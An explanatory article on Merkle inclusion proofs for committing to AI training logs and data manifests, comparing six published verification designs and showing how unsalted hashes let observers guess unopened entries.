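# Merkle inclusion proofs over AI training logs and the information they leak

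## What is a Merkle inclusion proof, and why use one for training records?

A Merkle inclusion proof is a short list of hashes that lets a person check that one record belongs to a large collection without seeing the other records. The person also needs the record itself and a single hash, called the root, which the collection's owner published or handed over earlier. These proofs are based on the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979. The version-control program Git, the Bitcoin network and the public logs of web certificates all use variants of it.

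AI oversight researchers want to apply the same tool to training records. A training log lists the events of a training run in order, with one entry per step, data batch or saved model checkpoint. A data manifest lists the items in a training dataset, with identifiers, hashes and details such as source and licence. A developer who hashes either one into a root fixes every entry in it, and can later show a regulator a single entry without showing the rest. The regulator also receives hashes that depend on the undisclosed entries, and needs the entry's position and the total number of entries to check the proof. How much an observer can infer from this extra information depends on how the developer built the tree and what the observer already knows.

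### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a line of text or a terabyte of model weights. The function is public and has no key, and the same input always gives the same output.

A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a brute-force search for one in SHA-256 takes around 2^128 evaluations, far more than any computer can perform. A hash function is one-way if nobody given only an output can feasibly find an input that produces it, provided the input came from a large enough range of possibilities, a condition that is very important for training records.

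### The seven-leaf tree

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives exact rules for a Merkle tree. It is an experimental specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but it notes that the mechanism would work for any binary data. If H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end, the leaf for an entry is H(0x00 || entry) and an inner node is H(0x01 || left || right), where 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes.

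The number of entries, n, need not be a power of two. The left subtree takes the largest power of two smaller than n, the right subtree takes the remainder, and the same rule applies inside each part until single entries are left. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. With the specification's own labels, the entries d0 to d6 give this tree:

```
root = H(0x01 || k || l)
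├── k = H(0x01 || g || h)
│   ├── g = H(0x01 || a || b)
│   │   ├── a = H(0x00 || d0)
│   │   └── b = H(0x00 || d1)
│   └── h = H(0x01 || c || d)
│       ├── c = H(0x00 || d2)
│       └── d = H(0x00 || d3)
└── l = H(0x01 || i || j)
    ├── i = H(0x01 || e || f)
    │   ├── e = H(0x00 || d4)
    │   └── f = H(0x00 || d5)
    └── j = H(0x00 || d6)
```

(The plain letter d is the hash of entry d3.) The last entry has no partner at the bottom, so its leaf j pairs with i one level up. Under the splitting rule, the number of leaves alone determines the tree's shape.

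The prefixes distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Without them, a dishonest developer could present the 64 bytes a || b as a log entry, and its hash would be g. By doing the same with c || d and e || f and adding the genuine d6, the developer would get a four-entry list with the same root as the seven-entry one. Because every leaf input starts with 0x00 and every node input with 0x01, this trick would require two different inputs with the same hash. Laurie and colleagues require this separation because it gives second-preimage resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find another list that matches a given root.

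### Checking one proof

Suppose a regulator wants to see d3. The developer sends the entry with c, g and l, the siblings of the nodes on the path from d3's leaf to the root. To check the proof, the regulator needs the root, the tree size (7) and the leaf index (3, counting from zero). The index can arrive with the proof, or the regulator may have picked it when choosing what to inspect.

The tree size and leaf index determine whether each sibling goes on the left or right. The verifier tracks the current node's position in its row and the last position in that row, which start at 3 and 6. If the current position is odd or is the last one, the sibling goes on the left; otherwise it goes on the right. After each step, the verifier halves both numbers, rounding down.

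```
start       H(0x00 || d3)      = d      position 3, last 6
sibling c   H(0x01 || c || d)  = h      3 is odd: c on the left


position 1, last 3
sibling g   H(0x01 || g || h)  = k      1 is odd: g on the left


position 0, last 1
sibling l   H(0x01 || k || l)  = root   0 is even: l on the right


position 0, last 0
```

The proof passes if the last position has reached 0 and the final hash equals the root that the regulator already held. For d6 the proof has only two hashes, i and k, because its leaf sits a level higher. (There the verifier also skips the row in which d6 has no partner, by halving both numbers an extra time.)

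Proofs stay short as logs grow. A log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a manifest of a billion items needs at most 30.

The source of the root and the tree size matters as much as the arithmetic. A developer who can supply a new root at inspection time can build a new tree to match it. The regulator should take the tree size from the same signed statement as the root, because the proof for d0, which consists of b, h and l, passes for any claimed size from five to eight. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a log's misbehaving operator can show different people inconsistent versions of the log. A regulator guards against this by comparing its root with the one that others received.

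Training runs last weeks or months, and a developer may want to commit to the log as it grows. A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing its entries. If the developer published the root k after four entries, the proof after seven entries is the single hash l, because H(0x01 || k || l) gives the new root. In general, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where n is the number of entries in the later log.

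A successful check of d3 shows that this exact entry is fourth in the list the developer committed to. It does not show that the entry is true, because a developer can hash a false record as easily as a true one. It also does not rule out training that the developer never logged.

### Binding and hiding

In cryptography, a commitment is a value that fixes a piece of data now and lets its owner disclose the data later. It should be binding, meaning the owner cannot later swap in different data, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data until the owner discloses it. *ZKBoost* (2026), a method for proving that a developer trained a decision-tree model correctly, relies on commitments with both properties.

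A Merkle root is binding because the hash function is collision resistant. Suppose a developer could open position 3 of the seven-leaf tree both as the true d3 and as a doctored version. Both checks go through the same three steps and end at the same root. If the inputs to the last hash differ between the two checks, the developer has found a collision. If they are the same, both checks arrived at the same k, and the same argument applies one level down. At the bottom the inputs must differ, because the entries do. So somewhere on the path two different inputs gave the same output, which collision resistance rules out.

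A hash function can be collision-resistant and still reveal its input, so that argument doesn't show that hashes keep log entries secret. Consider a contrived function that outputs a 0 followed by the input itself, unambiguously padded, if the input is shorter than 31 bytes. For any other input, it outputs a 1 followed by the SHA-256 hash. Finding a collision in this function is as hard as finding one in SHA-256, but anyone who sees the output for a short entry can read the entry in full.

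SHA-256 has no such defect, but a tree built from it by the rules above still does not hide its entries, because hashing is deterministic and public. An observer who knows that an entry is one of two candidates can hash both and see which one matches. Log entries often have few candidates. For example, a line that records the step number, batch size and learning rate has a fixed format and few plausible values. The one-way property of the hash protects only inputs that nobody can enumerate. To hide an entry, the developer has to include something unpredictable in the hash's input, such as a salt, which is a secret random value.

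Certificate Transparency never needed hiding, because its logs exist so that anyone can read every entry and spot a certificate that should not be there. A developer who uses the same construction for a confidential log gets binding but has to add hiding separately. Designs for auditing AI training do not always add it. For example, *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a provider carries out for a model's owner, assumes binding Merkle commitments and states that it offers no data privacy during disputes.

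### Why a regulator would want such proofs

Several AI rules depend on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, which only the developer can measure directly. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This figure is unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

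The EU's 10^25 threshold may change. The Commission's page on *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* said in 2026 that it was under review, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. In the United States, a federal threshold of 10^25 has only been proposed. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher.

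Wherever the threshold is set, the evidence that a model meets it comes from the provider. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that demonstrates it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) attributes this reliance on self-reporting to the lack of any technical means of verifying training. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with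 a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it has good reason to want evidence that takes little work to check.

Commitments make spot checks possible. The developer hands over the root before the regulator picks entries at random, so the developer cannot change the chosen entries undetected. If 1% of the entries in a log are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a log of a million entries, the 300 proofs total less than 200 kilobytes, not counting the entries themselves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes random sampling from pre-committed records to keep the overhead low. The regulator still needs a way to recognise a false entry, such as repeating the computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combined stored training transcripts with logs from the chips, partly so that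 a developer could not omit an entire run.

Developers have reasons to disclose as little as possible. A training log records methods that rivals would like to copy, and a manifest shows where the data came from. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is "strictly necessary", secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it. A request for 300 entries out of a million is easier to reconcile with that duty than a request for the whole log. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act as a whole sorts information by audience, with sensitive material going to narrow audiences under confidentiality and the public getting a summary of the training content.

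### Three observers

The information a commitment leaks depends on the observer. In the seven-leaf example, the developer has now published the log's root and opened d3 for the regulator.

The public has the root, a 32-byte hash that depends on all seven entries. If the developer publishes a signed statement with the tree size and a date, the public has those too.

The regulator holds the root, the log's size (7), the entry d3, its index (3) and the sibling hashes c, g and l. The hash c covers the entry d2, g covers d0 and d1, and l covers the last three entries. The regulator's file grows with each further opening, including those from new logs if the same developer returns with new models.

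The third observer is anyone who later obtains that file. It could be a thief, an official who changes employer, or a foreign regulator, since Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with authorities abroad under confidentiality arrangements. This person receives all at once what the regulator gathered over years, and may have no duty to keep it confidential. They may also be better at guessing what was hashed than the regulator was. A rival laboratory knows which training settings are plausible, and a publisher can hash the exact text of its own articles and compare the results. The duty to delete limits how long the official file exists, but it doesn't remove stolen copies, and anyone who keeps one can continue testing guesses against its hashes.

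## How do existing designs commit to training runs and datasets?

Several research groups have published designs that hash training records into Merkle trees. Most wanted to catch cheating, such as a cloud provider skipping part of a training job its client paid for, and treated confidentiality as secondary. The six designs below differ in what one leaf contains, whether it includes a salt, what the developer makes public, and who sees the opened entries. A developer cannot open less than one leaf, so the contents of a leaf limit how much can stay confidential. In these designs, a leaf may cover a single number or every weight in a model.

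### Trees over checkpoints

The earliest design is in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). A company paid to train a client's model saves the weights at regular intervals, hashes each checkpoint with SHA-256 and uses the hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree. If the client later suspects that the company didn't do the training properly, the client can ask an auditor to repeat it with the same data, settings and random seeds and build a second tree. If the two roots match, both runs produced the same weights at every checkpoint.

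If the roots differ, the two sides can use the tree to find where the runs diverged. Suppose the entries d0 to d6 of the seven-leaf tree are checkpoints. The two sides first compare k, the left child of the root. If they agree on k, the first four checkpoints are identical and the runs first differ at a later one. If they then disagree on i and on e, the runs were still identical at d3 and had diverged by d4. A judge can settle the dispute by repeating only the training between those two checkpoints. With a thousand checkpoints, the search takes about ten comparisons. A company that refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit.

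This works only if honest runs produce exactly the same weights, since one differing bit changes the hash. They normally don't, because computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, and different models of GPU (the chips used for training) add in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute at a higher precision than the final model needs, round after each operation, and record which way it rounded in close cases so that the auditor could round the same way. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per training step.

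The auditor in this scheme sees nearly everything. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme suits only auditors with whom the company is willing to share its weights. They also acknowledge that a rival method using zero-knowledge proofs leaks nothing about the client's data, but that method was far slower in their comparison.

*OVIG* also builds trees over checkpoints, but it tolerates small numerical differences. Before training, the model's owner posts the roots of the initial model and the dataset on a blockchain, together with the training rules, random seeds and data order in plain form. The model and dataset are public too. After training, the provider posts the root of the final model and a root over the states it saved every s steps. *OVIG* splits large objects into chunks and uses H(index || chunk) as each leaf, so identical chunks at different positions have different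 hashes.

After the provider posts its roots, a random value that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash of a later block, selects some of the intervals between saved states. The provider opens the states at both ends of each selected interval to a committee. The committee repeats the training from the first state and compares the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, at its own endpoint and at the committed one. It accepts differences no larger than those between honest runs on different hardware. The hashes therefore prove only which states the provider saved, and the committee checks the training itself outside the tree.

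A larger s means fewer saved states. In a modelled million-step run on the language model Qwen3-4B, saving every 2,000th state instead of every state cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Checking 5% of the intervals then added 14.3% to the computation. These figures assume the provider trains only about 25 million of the model's four billion parameters. The experiments also covered two smaller classifiers and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

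### A commitment to every training step

Peigné and colleagues aim at the largest training runs and commit to far more than checkpoints. Before training starts, the developer publishes one hash:

```
h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) || root(dataset) || root(initial weights) )
```

The arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the model's layers and the operations in each, the numerical precision, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the batch size, the random seeds and the way the servers exchange data. The developer keeps it private, and the auditor sees only its hash. The other two components are ordinary Merkle roots, so the developer can later prove that a certain batch belongs to the dataset or that a certain weight belongs to the initial model. (Elsewhere in the paper, Peigné and colleagues put the two roots in the opposite order. A standard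 would have to settle on one, because the order changes the hash.)

The developer can add a fourth component, the hash of a list of promises such as a maximum number of FLOP or steps, or a filter for the training data. The promised limits are public. Each later proof about a training step includes a running total of FLOP, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the limit. A regulator could use this to check that a model stayed below a threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

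During training, the developer also commits to intermediate results. A large language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another. At every step, the developer builds six Merkle trees per layer, each over one tensor (an array of numbers): the layer's input, the layer's output, and the attention mechanism's queries, keys, values and output. Peigné and colleagues leave out the attention scores because fast training software never writes them to the GPU's main memory, where the developer could hash them.

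Their overhead estimates use Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model with 126 layers. It would need 756 roots per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of numbers. The estimates allow for one leaf per number, so the smallest opening is tiny compared with a whole checkpoint.

A hash chain links the steps in order:

```
anchor_0 = H("ANCHOR/INIT" || h_commit)
anchor_t = H("ANCHOR/LINK" || anchor_(t-1) || Com(w_t) || h_t || t)
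```

Here t is the step number, Com(w_t) is a single hash over the tensors and optimiser state of that step, and h_t is a tag computed from network traffic. Every link contains the previous one, so a change to step 500 changes all later anchors. The chain contains only hashes, and anyone can recompute it without seeing a tensor. In the main description, the developer also publishes the separate roots of each step, which reveal the number of layers, but in the formal appendix the developer streams only Com(w_t) and the traffic tag.

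Before training, the auditor commits to a random seed. After the last step, the auditor signs the final anchor and then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and numbers to check. The developer therefore cannot cheat only where it knows nobody will check, and the auditor cannot change the selection after seeing the record. A sample of 1,000 steps will almost certainly expose a run in which 1% of the steps are false, but if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the sample has about a 1% chance of including it.

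The developer uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that the sampled numbers match the published roots and that the computation on them was correct, without revealing the numbers.

The chain commits the developer to a record, but the developer must still have the underlying data when the auditor asks for it. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so Peigné and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. To support checks across the whole run, the developer would have to keep the data from every step or reproduce old steps exactly from saved checkpoints. If the developer cannot produce matching data for a sampled entry, the auditor rejects the run rather than sampling another entry.

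### Tying the record to real hardware

The developer produces all the hashes described so far and could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. Peigné and colleagues therefore put a device on the cables between servers to hash the data passing through. Large models train on many servers that exchange weights and gradients at every step. If the software is deterministic, each step's inputs determine the exact bytes sent over the cables. The auditor can then demand proof that a number in a committed tensor also appears in the traffic that the device hashed.

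In the stronger version, the auditor installs and owns a passive network tap. In the weaker one, signed software on the developer's network cards does the hashing, which is easier to deploy but depends on the card makers. Both versions also count the exchanges between servers. A count higher than the declared number of steps reveals training that the developer left out of the log. Neither version captures traffic between GPUs inside one server, and a cluster without taps would go unchecked.

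The main text describes a plain SHA-256 tree over the network traffic. Because traffic is partly predictable, the formal appendix instead uses a keyed tag, h_t = F_K(traffic_t), which prevents an auditor without the key K from testing guesses about plausible traffic. The tap needs K to compute the tag, so K must be kept secret from the tap's owner. Peigné and colleagues assume that the key is kept safe and leave open the problem of a compromised tap.

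*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, also relies on network taps, but its author prefers a different check, in which the verifier receives only signed hashes and the developer stores the underlying data. When the verifier challenges a random part of the record, the developer loads that part into an isolated computing environment, which outputs an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The developer also gets a copy of everything the tap sends out and can recompute the hashes to check that the tap is not leaking secrets.

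Both network designs exist only on paper. Peigné and colleagues did measure how much it slows training to make the GPUs give the same result every time: training Llama 7B on eight H100 GPUs took 1.6% to 8.2% longer, depending on the length of the text. They only estimated the overhead of hashing, at 0.5% to 1.5%. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months and list thirteen open problems, including how to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in a tensor. The design covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, or reinforcement learning, both of which they describe as increasingly important for the most capable systems.

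### Trees over data and its use

The other three designs commit to the training data or to records of how the developer used it. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, wanted to detect tampering with labels. His test case was a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound, trained on about 9,600 clips. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made it mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. To catch such changes, he builds a tree with one leaf per clip:

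```
leaf = SHA-256( id || label || hash of audio file || hash of features )
```

The person training the model recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. The root can also go into a public log, which prevents later changes to the manifest. Because the leaf contains hashes of the files, not the files, a developer using this format could open a manifest entry without handing over the recording.

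*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026) proposes a training ledger for markets where sellers supply data to AI developers. The ledger starts with a Merkle root over the IDs of all training documents. After each step or checkpoint, the developer adds an entry with the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, the model's test results and a commitment to the current weights. A hash chain links the entries, and a final fingerprint contains the dataset root, the first and last weight commitments, the number of entries and the last hash in the chain.

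Unlike the chain by Peigné and colleagues, this one computes each link from the whole entry. The auditor must replay every entry from the start to check the chain, and needs the complete list of IDs to check the dataset root. The developer therefore cannot reveal one step and withhold the others.

The format can also let a developer change the dataset in two ways without changing the root. First, the root is computed over document IDs, so a developer could alter a document's text and keep its ID, unless the ID is computed from the text. Xu and colleagues also describe leaves that hash the documents themselves, which would prevent this, but their ledger uses the IDs. Second, when a row of the tree has an odd number of nodes, they duplicate the last one, so the list A, B, C has the same root as A, B, C, C. The Certificate Transparency rules avoid this by moving the unpaired node up a level.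 Xu and colleagues ran their pricing method on only 12 training examples per subject area, with a simple classifier in place of a language model, and reported no separate test of the ledger.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, the logging system that comes closest to a training log in the sense used here. It records when the developer took in each data sample, whether the sample was used for training or testing, and how strongly it influenced the model's predictions. The system periodically builds a Merkle tree with recent log entries as its leaves and puts the root on a blockchain, while the entries stay in the developer's own storage. If a sample belongs to a person, the log stores the SHA-256 hash of that person's ID instead of the ID.

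Someone with the right access can enter a hashed ID and receive all entries about that person, each with its inclusion proof. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a participant in a brain-imaging study of ADHD. The resulting report gave the participant's role in training, the time of last use and a score for influence on the model. It also listed the hashed IDs of the people whose predictions this participant's data had helped most, who belonged to the same diagnostic group. Opening one person's entries can disclose something about other people, even if the accompanying hashes reveal nothing.

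Chen and colleagues ran the system on 60,000 small photographs and on two medical datasets with 871 and 582 people. The logs for the photographs grew to about 1.2 gigabytes over 100 passes through the data. Training with the system took under 2% longer than without it on the photographs, but two to three times as long on the medical data. In every run, the recomputed roots matched the ones on the blockchain. The system does not protect against an operator who suppresses entries before hashing them.

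### The designs side by side

In the table, "salt" covers any secret random value in the input of a leaf or another commitment.

| Design | One leaf | Salt | Public | Opened to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | All weights at one checkpoint | None | Nothing required | Data, settings, seeds and rounding record, to a trusted auditor |
| *OVIG* | Position and one chunk of a model, dataset or saved state | None | Initial model, dataset, training rules and all roots | Saved states around the sampled intervals, to a committee |
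| Peigné and colleagues | One number in a tensor; for network traffic, a block of bytes | None specified for tensors or data; secret key for traffic tags | Initial commitment, roots, traffic tags, training length and schedule | Nothing directly; the auditor receives zero-knowledge proofs |
| Dahme | ID, label and two file hashes of one clip | None | Root, if the developer chooses | Whole dataset, to the person training the model |
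| Xu and colleagues | One document ID | None for IDs; random value for weights | Nothing yet; blockchain publication is future work | All IDs and ledger entries, to an auditor |
| Chen and colleagues | One log entry | None | Root of each batch of entries | Entries about one person or sample, to authorised users and auditors |

None of the six designs specifies a salt for its data or log leaves. This matters little in *OVIG*, which works with public data, and in Dahme's paper, which makes no claim about privacy. The scheme by Srivastava and colleagues relies on a trusted auditor and does not need a public root.

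The other three do make claims about privacy. Chen and colleagues list "privacy preservation" as a benefit of publishing only the root, on the grounds that the raw logs stay private and "only their cryptographic fingerprint is public". Xu and colleagues write that a Merkle tree commits to a dataset "without revealing individual documents". Xu and colleagues add a random value to their weight commitments and explain that this value provides the hiding, but they add no such value to their document leaves.

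Peigné and colleagues make the most exact claim, which is that an auditor should learn nothing from the proofs beyond a public record. They say this record consists of the initial commitment, the public training settings, the length of training, the roots, the traffic tags, the sizes of the proofs, the sampled positions and the outcome. Their argument relies on the developer's commitments being hiding, but they specify a random value only for the commitment that protects the auditor's seed. They describe none for the Merkle trees over the developer's data and tensors, so anyone who builds the system would have to add random values there for the argument to hold.

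## Can someone guess the entries that were never opened?

Someone can guess an unopened entry if it has few plausible versions and the developer hashed it without a salt. In the seven-leaf tree, the inclusion proof for d3 contains c, which is H(0x00 || d2). The regulator asked only about d3, but can now hash possible versions of d2 until one gives c. The search runs on the regulator's own computer, so the developer cannot detect it or limit the number of attempts.

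The first hash in a proof is nearly always the plain hash of one unopened entry. Under the Certificate Transparency rules, entries pair up from the left, so an entry's first sibling is its neighbour's leaf. The only exception is the last entry in a log of odd length, such as d6, whose proof starts with i, which covers both d4 and d5. But d6 is more exposed than the other entries, because its leaf j appears in the proofs for both d4 and d5. The proof for d4 consists of f, j and k, so it contains the plain hashes of two unopened entries.

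### Guessing one log entry

Suppose the developer logs one line every thousand steps, and the regulator opens d3:

```
d3 (opened)     step=4000 lr=0.0003 loss=2.4871 time=2026-09-14T10:42:07
d2 (unopened)   step=3000 lr=0.0003 loss=?.???? time=2026-09-14T??:??:??
```

The opened line shows the regulator the exact format, which matters because one extra space would change the hash. The step number of d2 follows from its position, and the learning rate (lr) did not change between the two entries. The regulator therefore has to guess only the loss, which measures the model's error, and the time. A loss between 1.0000 and 2.9999 has 20,000 possible values, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying them gives 1,728,000,000 candidates, or about 2^31.

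A gaming graphics card can test them all almost instantly. A benchmark of the password-recovery program Hashcat, posted as *ASUS TUF Gaming Edition RTX 4090*, recorded one card computing 22.1 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. At that speed the whole search takes 0.08 seconds. The benchmark uses short inputs. A long log line takes several times as long to hash, but the search would still finish within about a second. An attacker doesn't need data-centre hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, researchers at Specops found that a newer gaming card, the RTX 5090, outperformed Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X at this kind of work.

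A candidate whose hash matches is almost certainly the real entry. With 2^31 candidates and 2^256 possible hashes, the chance that any wrong candidate matches is about 1 in 2^225.

The guessing attack doesn't require a weakness in SHA-256. Finding an input that produces an arbitrary hash is still far from feasible for the full 64-step function. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) does it only for versions reduced to 19 or 20 steps.

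The estimate of 2^31 overstates how many guesses the regulator needs, because the opened entry also helps narrow them. Steps take a fairly regular amount of time, and the loss changes slowly. If the regulator can place d2 within a particular minute and its loss within a range of 0.1, only about 60,000 candidates remain.

Extra fields make entries harder to guess. If the log records time in milliseconds, the number of candidates rises a thousandfold and the search takes 78 seconds. If each line also contains a gradient norm (the overall size of the adjustment signal) with 10,000 plausible values, the search takes nine days. An entry that includes the hash of a new checkpoint is safe from anyone who cannot reproduce the checkpoint. But developers choose log fields for their usefulness in training, and may not notice that removing one makes the rest guessable.

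Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018) ran into the same problem in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, which describes an Ethereum contract that pays whoever trains the best model on an organiser's dataset. The organiser first publishes a hash of each small group of data points, ideally five per group. The contract randomly picks which groups the organiser must reveal for training, and the others stay secret as test data until submissions close. A contestant who recovered the test data early could train on it and win.

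In the first version, the organiser hashed each group on its own. Kurtulmus and Daniel realised that contestants could attack these hashes with rainbow tables, precomputed tables for finding the input behind a hash, and that the same table would work against every contract with the same data format. So they had the organiser append a different random number to each group before hashing it.

### Guessing several entries at once

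The proof for d3 also contains g, which covers both d0 and d1. An observer who has only g cannot check a guess for d0 without also guessing d1, because the correct a combined with a wrong b gives a hash that is no closer to g than any other. With 1.7 billion versions of each entry, there are 3.0 × 10^18 pairs to try, or about 2^61. Each further entry under the same hash multiplies that number by 1.7 billion.

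| Hash in the proof for d3 | Entries covered | Candidates | Time on one RTX 4090, at benchmark speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | d2 | 2^31 | 0.08 seconds |
| g | d0 and d1 | 2^61 | 4.3 years |
| l | d4, d5 and d6 | 2^92 | 7 billion years |

A search of 2^61 candidates would stop a curious official with one computer, but not a rival AI laboratory. A thousand such cards would finish in under two days at benchmark speed, or a few days with realistic inputs. The entries are also related, so if the observer can work out the time of d1 to within a minute from the time of d0, there are only 1.2 million candidates for d1 to test with each version of d0. The search then takes one card about 26 hours.

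Leaves that hold very little data also lose this protection. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, a leaf can be a single number in the 16-bit format BF16, which has only 65,536 possible values. If the developer opened one weight with an ordinary inclusion proof, the verifier could immediately find the neighbouring weight by trying every value. The next hash in the proof covers two weights, so it has about 4.3 billion candidates. Peigné and colleagues avoid this during audits by keeping the inclusion proofs inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor never sees the sibling hashes.

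### Recognising public data

The number of candidates grows with the number of entries only if the observer is unsure about each entry. A subtree that contains a public dataset in its published order has a single candidate, however large it is. Anyone with a copy of the dataset can rebuild the subtree, and a matching hash confirms that the developer used the data.

Suppose the seven-leaf tree is a data manifest and d0 to d3 are the four files of a public dataset. The proof for d4 contains k, which covers exactly those files. The regulator can download the files, write the four manifest entries in the format of d4, and compute k. In a manifest of 2^20 (about a million) entries, each proof contains hashes of subtrees that cover 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288 unopened entries. A large public dataset could fill several of those subtrees.

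The observer may not know where in the manifest the dataset starts, but this hardly slows the search. Let T(h, p) be the hash of the subtree that covers 2^h consecutive items, starting with item p of the public dataset:

```
T(0, p) = H(0x00 || item p)
T(h, p) = H(0x01 || T(h-1, p) || T(h-1, p + 2^(h-1)))
```

Each row of this calculation reuses the one before it, so about 20 million hashes cover every starting position and subtree size for a dataset of a million items. A gaming graphics card computes them in a fraction of a second.

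The developer's additions to the entries can defeat the test, depending on how they vary. If every entry contains the same unknown download date, the observer can repeat the calculation for each plausible date, but if each entry has its own unpredictable internal number, the observer can't recompute the subtree's hash. Filtering the public dataset only partly prevents a match, because if the developer removed one document, the subtrees on either side of the gap still match. A failed match is weak evidence that the guessed documents are absent, because a different file format or a single changed character would also cause it.

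If the public dataset makes up the whole manifest, an observer can check a guess against the dataset root alone, without an inclusion proof. In the ledger by Xu and colleagues, the leaves contain only document IDs, so a list of the IDs would be enough to recompute the root. Similarly, when a developer starts from an openly released model and publishes the root of the initial weights, anyone can confirm which model it was, provided the tree format is public.

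### Matching hashes from different runs

Someone who collects proofs from several training runs can learn about the data without guessing anything. The same entries in the same order always give the same hash. If a regulator has proofs from two manifests and both contain the same hash for a subtree of 65,536 entries, the two models shared those entries, though the regulator may have no idea what they are. If the manifests come from different companies, the match could reveal that both bought data from the same supplier.

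Training logs rarely match by accident because their entries contain timestamps, so a match is more informative. Suppose a developer trains a model up to d3, then continues training it in two different ways and copies the first four log entries into both logs. Both trees contain the same hash k, which shows that the two models have a common ancestor.

Under the Certificate Transparency rules, a subtree has the same hash wherever it sits in the tree, so data can match across positions. *OVIG* includes positions in its leaves, so only data at the same position can match.

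### Does publishing only the root protect privacy?

Chen and colleagues claim that FG-Trac preserves privacy by publishing only a root. In practice, this holds for a large batch of varied log entries. FG-Trac's entries include times, the amount of computation used and scores for each sample's influence, and an outsider would have to guess all of them at once. But the protection depends on the entries being unpredictable. If a batch has only one entry, its root is that entry's leaf, so an outsider has only that entry to guess. A batch of routine entries might have so few possible versions that an outsider could try them all.

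The protection is weaker against people who receive inclusion proofs. A participant who asks FG-Trac for their own records gets a proof with each one, and the siblings in it can be the hashes of other people's entries. One type of entry records whether the system used a person's data for training, validation or testing. Suppose such an entry contains only the person's hashed ID, the role and the time to the second. The participant knows this format from their own entry. With 582 people in the ADHD dataset, three roles and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 151 million candidates for each day, which one graphics card can test in under a hundredth of a second.

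Encryption could prevent this if the leaves were hashes of the encrypted data, because an observer without the key could not test guesses. The FG-Trac prototype stores its logs encrypted, but Chen and colleagues define the tree over the log entries and write that anyone with an entry and its proof can check it. This suggests that the leaves are hashes of the readable entries.

The hashed IDs are also unsalted, so anyone with a list of possible IDs can hash the list and look for matches. If the IDs were eight-digit patient numbers, there would be only 100 million to try. Chen and colleagues did something similar in their test on public photographs. They matched the pseudonymous IDs in the log against the public dataset to display the photographs that had influenced a prediction. An FG-Trac report also lists the hashed IDs of other participants in the same diagnostic group, so matching those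 IDs could disclose a diagnosis.

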